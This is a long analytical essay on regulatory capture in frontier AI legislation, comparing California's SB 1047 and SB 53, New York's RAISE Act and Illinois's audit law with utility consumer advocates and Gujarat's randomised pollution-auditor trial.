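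Election money has more clearly favored opponents of strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes heavy regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It raised $125 million that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in 2025, to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

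Andreessen Horowitz thus makes the first accusation and is a target of the second. Leading the Future says it favours a single national framework over a patchwork of state laws. That position is respectable, but it does not specify how strict the national framework would be. On the podcast *Organized Money*, the journalists Dayen and Stoller (2026) say the AI giants want "all the money in the world, and absolutely no liability".

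### How the bills changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or models with similar abilities. It set no minimum training cost, so it would have reached smaller developers as computing power became cheaper. By June it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The Assembly committee then made the bill stricter. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could claim an exemption for a harmless model only by certifying it before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense but, contrary to what the Chamber wanted, abolished it. Every developer of a model above the threshold would therefore have to assess the risks. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028.

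Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to stop the state from punishing companies before any harm occurred. In August he dropped the division, though he kept a board to write rules, and limited fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

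Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, which became SB 53.

| Text | Scope | Duties before release | Maximum fine | Enforcement |
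|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training costs | Safety protocol and ability to shut down before training; tests and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | Attorney General; new board writes rules |
| SB 53, before the last amendments | Full duties for developers with revenue above $100m | Publish safety protocol and model reports; outside audits from 2030 | $10m | Attorney General, with power to adjust the scope |
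| SB 53, as enacted | Models above 10²⁶ operations; full duties for developers with revenue above $500m | Publish safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1m | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100m on computing power for frontier models | Safety protocol, safeguards and repeatable tests; no release at unreasonable risk | $10m, then $30m | Attorney General |
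| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | $1m, then $3m | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The most important change in the enacted laws is that they instead require large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes this as a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the plans. A company can therefore comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

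The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act was already weaker than the bill Bores had introduced that March. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, called for safety plans specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. In the June version, a plan only had to "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still required developers to keep their test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but the final law dropped this requirement.

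The duty to report accidents also shrank. Under the June version, a company whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) were stolen had to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The final text, New York State Senate *S. 8828*, lists such a theft as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 has the same limit, so under either law the warning may come too late to prevent harm.

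The smaller fines may not deter a large company. Suppose it would gain $20 million by launching a model before finishing the required risk summary. A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence in New York, would leave it with a profit even if the state caught it every time. Under the earlier New York text, a repeat offender could be fined up to $30 million, so launching early would have lost money on average if the chance of receiving the maximum fine was above two-thirds. Bad publicity may also deter the company, but neither state can set how much the company would lose from it.

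Some changes favoured the public. Both final laws apply to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas the threshold in earlier versions of each was about 100. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. New York's final law also created an office with power to make rules, which the June version did not.

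### Who asked for the changes

The legislature's account supports the second accusation. The Assembly committee wrote that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" and listed a dozen changes, but it did not say which company had requested each change. The origins of some changes to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act are clearer.

| Change | Who wanted it | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
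| SB 1047: $100m minimum training cost | Start-ups and open-source developers | Small firms |
| SB 1047: no duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | California Chamber of Commerce and open-source developers | Developers of open models, large and small |
| SB 1047: no new division; fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Large firms |
| SB 53: no audits, lower fines, confidential reports on models used internally | Opponents of the bill, not named individually | Large firms |
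| SB 53: full duties start at $500m in revenue instead of $100m | Opponents of the bill, not named individually | Medium-sized firms |
| RAISE Act: no ban on unreasonably risky releases; lower fines | Governor Kathy Hochul, who wanted to match California | Large firms |
| RAISE Act: new office with power to make rules | Hochul and the bill's sponsors | The public |

The removal of the audits is the best candidate for capture through weak rules. The committee itself said that the bill's opponents influenced the text, and the change went against advice the state had commissioned from Newsom's experts, who had stressed independent evaluation. Compulsory audits were also possible to legislate, as Illinois showed by adopting them in July 2026.

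But Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, and he might have vetoed this one if it had kept the audits and the $10 million fines. In that case, the concessions gave Californians a weak law instead of none. To establish capture, one would have to know what Newsom would have signed and how far the companies had influenced his view. It is hard to infer their influence from his veto of SB 1047, because his published reasons overlap with the industry's arguments, but an independent governor might also have had them.

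When New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that California's text replaced much of the bill's. Companies that had obtained a concession in California therefore got much of it in New York too.

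Matching state laws are cheaper to follow, which is a good reason for New York to copy California's. Hochul may also have been considering how the federal government would respond. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* points out that she signed the law soon after President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. A law similar to California's would leave New York less exposed to being singled out.

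### Who gets the exemption

Small developers mostly don't face heavy costs under these laws, which suggests that the leading companies didn't write them to exclude newcomers. In both states, a developer below the 10²⁶ threshold has no duties under the law, however much it earns. A developer above the threshold with revenue of $500 million or less must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

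Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small developers, so a revenue threshold of $500 million removes the costs that would most protect established firms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, reviewed an early version of the New York bill in *RTFB the RAISE Act*. He cites a forecast that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be making expensive smaller copies of them. He wrote that the bill would have "zero impact on everyone else".

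More surprisingly, Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 praised the exemption for smaller companies, while the bill's industry critics objected to that exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, wrote that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

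Removing the exemption would have imposed costs on small competitors of the associations' largest members, which fits the first accusation. But the associations tried to weaken the bill in almost every other respect. They called the $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They may have expected a bill that burdened start-ups to attract more opponents. Lawmakers kept the size threshold, but the associations may also have been right about the danger, since Newsom's experts had warned that such a threshold could miss important developers.

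The accusation of capture is stronger when it concerns open models than when it concerns small companies. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for the safety of a modified copy until someone had retrained it with about a third of the original computing power. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could meet this duty, because a few hundred thousand words of new training data can change a model's behaviour. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor and block such changes, but it can't do so once it has published the model's weights.

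The rule would therefore have favoured closed models even though it applied equally to open ones. That may have been good policy if open models were more dangerous. It would also have hurt Meta, which was not a start-up but was then the largest American publisher of open models. The final text kept that limit and added that responsibility would pass to someone else only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no rule against risky releases, so the problem mostly disappeared.

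Anthropic still gained something from SB 53. It told lawmakers that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed, and that without it, rivals would be tempted to cut back on safety to compete. A former congressional staffer described a similar motive to Wei and colleagues, that of making competitors pay to catch up. Under SB 53, those competitors were mainly other very large companies. If the public is safer because they have to publish their plans too, Anthropic's advantage is not evidence of capture.

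### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state regulation have also tried to override it with federal law, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump issued his executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remained in force and New York's is still due to start in January.

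The argument for pre-emption is partly practical. The R Street Institute counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in a single year, and a small company might struggle to follow even a fraction of them. Anthropic also says it would prefer a federal law. But Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban because it would have stopped the states from acting and set no national standard.

California and New York address part of the problem less drastically by letting their officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's own or stricter. A developer could then follow one procedure for both states and the federal government. If Congress replaced the state laws with an equally strict national law, companies would save money and the public would lose little. Overriding them without an equally strict replacement would look much more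 like capture through weak rules, though proving capture would still require evidence of lobbying.

### A waiver for the President's adviser

Sacks played an important part in the campaign against state laws. The executive order required officials to consult him when choosing which laws to challenge. He remained a partner in Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, while working part-time for the White House as a "special government employee".

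American law makes it a crime for officials to take part in particular matters that affect their own finances. The person responsible for an official's appointment can waive the ban in writing if they decide the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He had sold or begun to sell some of his investments, and White House lawyers concluded that the rest were not substantial enough to matter.

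In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with links to AI. The filings did not give the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency holdings or the dates he sold the others. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

A waiver that compares an investment with an official's total wealth can miss the incentive the investment creates. For someone with $500 million, a stake worth 1% of that fortune may look trivial, but it is $5 million, many times a public salary. In the economic model of the silent official, existing wealth doesn't enter the calculation. Britain was stricter with Ian Hogarth, who had to sell his shares in Anthropic, whereas a waiver lets an official keep the investment and take part in the decision.

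Sacks's investments gave him a reason to oppose rules that burden start-ups, just as Anthropic's business gives it a reason to support rules it already follows. Neither interest shows that its holder is wrong. Sacks opposed heavy regulation before he took office, so he would probably have given the President much the same advice without the investments. The two-part test requires evidence that the investments changed the policy, which the disclosures can't provide. The White House could at least have made the question easier to examine by publishing the value of each holding and a list of the decisions the waiver allowed him to join.

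Like Sacks, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had links with investors. He had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Such links might lead to cultural capture even if every official sold all their shares, because start-up investors and the people who run large laboratories tend to have different concerns.

### The dispute of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the federal government was restricting AI models without a law written for the purpose. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. After informal negotiations, officials lifted both restrictions within weeks.

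Negotiations of this kind carry a high risk of capture because outsiders can inspect little of them. A company could obtain lenient treatment by promising an unrelated investment, or an official could hurt the company's rival, and neither would have to appear in a published decision. There is no evidence that either happened. A company that has had to withdraw a product at short notice may also want a proper law simply because it would make the government more predictable.

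The dispute grew in September, when OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and Anthropic said that the government should be able to block the release of certain powerful models. The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026), a conservative opinion article, accepted that some of the companies' concern might be genuine, but argued that they could afford to comply with a complicated federal system while a start-up might not. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, made the same charge more bluntly. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) attacked the companies' request for antitrust relief as an attempt to form a cartel.

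Conservatives were not alone in this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each side in the dispute treats doubts about the companies as an argument for its own policy, so it is easy to overlook that someone can distrust the companies' proposals and still want strict rules.

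The Patriot Post's article on the companies' motives also raised the possibility that a developer whose model caused harm could cite the government's approval as a defence. The company would then have obtained both kinds of capture: weaker liability and an approval process that keeps out newcomers. Dayen and Stoller, writing from the political left, make a similar complaint about liability. The existing New York law gives no such protection, because it leaves every duty under other laws in place. A federal bill that replaced those duties with an official approval would deserve much more suspicion.

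A federal power to block releases could also do more to exclude rivals than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A start-up can publish a safety plan fairly quickly, but it might run out of money while it waits for permission to sell its only product. The risk would depend on the threshold, the deadline for a decision and the right to appeal. No one can apply the two-part test until Congress passes a law with those details, because the test requires a policy outcome.

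The largest companies also disagree about what they want. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. So whatever Congress decides, some very large company will have lobbied for it. Evidence that a company got what it asked for will therefore prove very little about capture, and the argument will depend on whether the lobbying changed the result and whether the public is worse off.

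### An expert agency for technology

Ramzanali and Lenhart proposed a different solution on 2 December 2026. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety tests and transparency, encourage competition, and protect personal data. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to new technologies instead of writing suitable ones. In their view, rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but are incomplete, because those developers depend on cloud computing, app stores and data markets that the government never properly regulated.

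They are sceptical of Hassabis's model. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves and oversees its work. An AI body without such a law or supervisor would leave companies to write and enforce their own standards. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight.

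The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would address two of the concerns behind the House of Lords committee's safeguards, because it would give the government its own experts and would have to consider competition when it regulated safety. The same staff would have to ask whether a rule protected the public and whether newcomers could afford to comply with it. No existing British or American body has to ask both questions about foundation models. Like most federal agencies, the new agency would also normally have to publish draft rules for comment.

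Current state laws contain fewer safeguards against capture than have been proposed. California's Department of Technology must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can act on the advice. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope directly. New York's new office will recommend changes to that state's law in annual reports from 2028. It will also collect the names of anyone who owns 5% or more of a large private developer, which could help expose conflicts of interest if officials had to declare their own investments for comparison with that list.

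Neither law requires policy red teaming or a measure of the effect on competition. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would instead have brought in outside views through a five-member board, with one seat each reserved for the AI industry, the open-source community and academia. The board would have supervised the Frontier Model Division, and the Assembly committee hoped the reserved seats would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias". But they would also have given an industry representative a vote on which models the bill covered.

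An expert agency can be captured too. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of a regulator that protected established airlines, had plenty of expertise and full control over who could enter the market. A duty to encourage competition might have made its refusals to admit new airlines harder to defend, but the effect of such a duty depends on the people who apply it. Congress would need to decide who could run the new agency and what they could own. Otherwise a president could appoint an AI investor to lead it and sign another waiver.

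## Paying for independence: utility consumer advocates and pollution auditors

Even an expert agency hears mostly from the companies it regulates. When governments ask outsiders to check those companies, the companies often choose and pay the outsiders. Researchers have measured the effects of two reforms in other industries that changed who pays. Many American states fund an office to argue for electricity customers, and the Indian state of Gujarat stopped some factories from choosing their own pollution auditors.

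### A publicly funded opponent

In the United States, state commissions set the prices that many electricity companies may charge. In a "rate review", the company presents its costs and asks for a return on its shareholders' money, and the commission decides what to allow. The company brings lawyers, accountants and years of data. Households pay the bill, but the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains that the proceedings were too complicated for them to realistically take part.

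States began to create consumer advocates in the early 1970s, partly out of concern that utilities had captured their regulators. These publicly funded offices argue for customers. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states with such an office and know of none that has abolished it. A typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. The money usually comes from the state budget or a charge on utility bills, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy (2022), and the governor often appoints the head.

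The advocate has a right to see everything the utility files in a rate case. It can hire expert witnesses, dispute figures from the company or the commission's staff, negotiate a settlement, and appeal to the state courts. It has no vote, so its influence comes from the commission's duty to base decisions on the evidence. A court may overturn a ruling that ignores a credible witness without explanation.

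In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for an extra $337 million a year and a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, one of the state's advocates, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, which was less than its own staff had recommended. It might have done so without the advocate's involvement, so a comparison of many cases is more useful.

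### Lower returns and fewer reviews

Fremeth and colleagues examined all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. They adjusted for factors including fuel costs, interest rates, the party in power and the size of the commission's staff. Utilities usually choose when to ask for a review and may wait if they expect a hostile hearing, so the cases that reach a commission are not a random sample. The researchers also corrected for this.

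| Outcome | Estimated difference in states with an advocate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Return the commission allows | 0.45 percentage points lower | $7.9 million a year for an average utility; $6 on a household's annual bill |
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower | Across all states, with or without an advocate, a utility had a review about every 3.6 years |
| Household prices relative to business prices | Ratio lower by 0.12, from an average of 1.38 | $42 on a household's annual bill |

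The fall in returns is modest compared with the average return of 13.5%, but large for an office that costs so little. Households saved more from the shift of costs to businesses. Most advocates have a duty to represent all customers, but many are appointed by elected politicians, who have an electoral reason to favor households. The estimate of this cost shift is the weakest of the three, because it depends on only three states that created an office between 1990 and 2007.

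The drop in rate reviews may mean that utilities controlled their costs more carefully because they expected a challenge, or that they postponed cases they thought they would lose. Either way, utilities kept much of their control over when the advocate got a hearing.

These results show that a funded opponent can probably shift a regulator's decisions, but not that it reduced capture, because a lower return is not always better for the public. The advocates corrected a mistake if commissions had been too generous, but if the returns had been about right, cutting them could discourage investment and leave customers with an unreliable grid ten years later.

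### Why some states have an advocate

States chose whether to create an advocate, and their reasons might also explain the lower returns. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that Democratic governments were more likely to create one when they were unsure of re-election, seemingly to protect their policy from their successors. Such governments might also have appointed commissioners who were tough on utilities, and those commissioners could have lowered returns without the advocate's help.

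Fremeth and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a state, such as a long tradition of consumer politics. But the comparison depends on the 16 states that created an office after 1980, and 12 of those did so between 1981 and 1984, shortly before allowed returns began to fall across the country. The adjustment for interest rates should account for much of that fall, though some other national change in the same years could still be mistaken for the advocates' effect.

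Fremeth and colleagues also tried a less direct method. Twenty states have an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the state government but takes no part in rate cases. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have a consumer advocate, so the researchers used this link to predict which states had an advocate, then compared returns using the prediction. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 percentage points.

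This works only if ombudsmen are related to returns solely through advocates. Fremeth and colleagues expected ombudsmen to predict advocates because both suggest a state that sympathises with consumers. But such a state might also press its commission for lower returns in other ways. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain.

### No hearing, no advocate

A consumer advocate for AI would need a formal case to take part in. Electricity advocates get their influence from cases in which the company must file evidence and the regulator must give reasons that a court can review. Under California's SB 53, a developer publishes its own safety plan and no official has to approve it, so an advocate would have no decision to contest.

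Fremeth and colleagues point out that Britain has created consumer bodies on the American model, with substantial resources and rights, but that British regulators are less obliged than American ones to answer these bodies' arguments. Officials could therefore ignore even excellent evidence from a British AI advocate. Parliament would need to require officials to publish an answer, as it would for a red team's objections.

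Formal hearings are also becoming somewhat less important in electricity regulation. American advocates told Katz and Schneider (2023) that they now also had to work through task forces, working groups, legislative hearings and press conferences. A small office can't attend all of these, and its right to see a company's filings may not apply in them. Much of AI policy already happens in such settings, including the private negotiations between the White House and developers in 2026.

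It is also harder to say what an AI advocate should argue for. Most electricity customers want lower bills, but the public wants AI to be both safe and affordable. An office with a duty to promote safety might support a licence that only three companies could afford, while an office for AI users might oppose every costly test. To guard against both kinds of capture, a government could give one office both duties and make it publish the conflicts between them, or fund two small offices that would argue with each other.

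### Readings just below the limit

Advocates can do little without accurate evidence, and much of the evidence on pollution in Gujarat was false. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plants hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

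The board recertified auditors every two years, no auditor could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

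Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants into a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

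- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements most closely earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

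The researchers also had engineers repeat some of the readings that auditors took under the old system. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

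Readings may cluster below a limit because plants clean up just enough to pass, or because the industry persuaded officials to set the limit where most plants could meet it, which would be regulatory capture. Both explanations were unlikely here, because repeat measurements showed that the real emissions did not cluster below the limit and that the auditors were making numbers up.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%, so some were still cheating. The most useful evidence comes from firms that worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more honestly about plants assigned to it at random than about plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

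The plants then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system raised the estimate, which falls by a third to a half when the researchers limit the effect of the most extreme readings.

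The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above. Truthful reports therefore gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up, but gave the others very little reason to do so.

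### Four changes at once

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every plant in the new system received all the changes at once. Measuring each change and every combination of them would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Even a larger trial might not measure the effect of each change separately, because the changes depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient so as to be chosen again. If the state assigns auditors at random but nobody repeats their work, a plant can bribe them. If only their pay rises, auditors might keep inventing readings and make more profit.

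The study offers limited evidence about the effects of individual parts of the package. Pollution readings under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. But all the auditors in that system became eligible at once, so there was no randomized comparison group without the bonus. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after someone unexpectedly checked one of their plants. A government that adopts only the cheapest part of the package should not expect the 80% reduction.

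### From a trial to a state policy

Gujarat kept much of the reform. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the research, the board approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. It included random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015, so officials have no say in which auditor a plant gets. Plants now pay the fixed fee themselves. Neither organisation mentions a bonus for accuracy.

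The later evidence is less encouraging. In May 2022, *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's review of air pollution in Gujarat, described problems in the audit reports of 26 units for 2017 to 2019. Air readings in the reports didn't match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. The board had not pursued auditors over missing data, and the public could not see the reports. In February 2018 the state had also abolished 223 of the board's posts, although the board's workload had grown several times over since 2008.

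The review did not test random assignment. Its 26 units included power stations and refineries, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the trial, and honest readings can differ from one day to another. But the review does show that a better way of choosing auditors is no substitute for a regulator with enough staff to read their reports. India has since adopted national rules that also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

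### Who will choose the auditors in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. The audits are annual and start in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has complied with the law. The audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

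| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate with a later bonus for accuracy | The developer, but not according to the result |
| What the auditor checks | Emissions and pollution controls | The same | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework |
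| Who sees the result | The plant and the regulator | The same | The public sees a high-level summary |

The law has real safeguards. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. The developer then has 30 days to publish the summary, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

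But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* pointed out before the bill became law. Even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed, the auditor can still lose next year's contract. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the client for another four years, for a total profit of $2 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000 in expected profit, even if no one breaks any rule about fees.

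Illinois could remove most of this motive by keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning them at random. Developers would pay a fixed amount into a common fund, and a second team would repeat part of each year's work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI laboratory surely would. A developer could object to an auditor who also worked for a rival, but it would have to give its reasons to the state.

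Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to build that expertise. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of its trial. If only two firms could audit an advanced AI developer, random assignment would still help, because leniency would not win either firm more work. But the state would find it hard to dismiss either one.

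### METR and the three dismissals

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on that developer for access. METR, a non-profit research group, tests how well advanced models can carry out long tasks and whether they might escape human control. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. It has no general legal right to test a model before release. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

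Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than the developer's own testers do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measuring how thoroughly a model has been tested by multiplying each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. In its illustrative weights, full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and ordinary customer access counts as 0.2.

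On this measure, 1,000 hours of work by a fully independent team with a customer's access would count as 200. The developer's own staff might have full access but an independence weight of 0.2, so their 1,000 hours would also count as 200. A company could therefore cancel much of the benefit of an evaluator's independence by limiting what the evaluator can see.

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

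The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may overlap. A company has to protect some secrets, such as security weaknesses attackers could use, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But OpenAI wrote the policies, announced the breach and decided the penalty, and outsiders can't examine the messages. Even if the company was right, other employees may now say less to METR.

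SB 315 would help with part of this problem, because an employee who gives the official auditor a necessary document is helping the company obey the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes further protection for whistleblowers, including an anonymous internal reporting system, with monthly updates for the person reporting, and access to the Attorney General's hotline. These measures would do less to protect employees in ordinary conversations with an evaluator that has no official role under the law.

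### Private regulators competing for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a larger role for private bodies. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents or hiring software that does not discriminate. It would license private regulators that could show they achieved those results, and every company would have to hire one. The private regulators would write detailed rules, monitor their clients and punish violations, and the government would audit the regulators.

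Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards bodies make choices about values that elected governments should make. In their view, competition would reward private regulators for inventing better ways to monitor AI, perhaps using AI tools. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably have to buy private regulators' services.

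Supporters of such a market can argue that many regulators are harder to capture than one. Suppose there are five, and a developer has a 30% chance of winning over each of them, independently. The chance that it wins over all five is only about 0.2%, compared with 30% for a single state regulator. But a developer that can choose its regulator needs only one lenient one, and the chance that at least one of the five is lenient is

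1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Competition therefore makes capture easier if companies are free to choose their regulator. If the government assigned regulators at random, each developer would have a 30% chance of getting a lenient one, the same as under the single regulator. However, a failure would no longer affect every developer at once.

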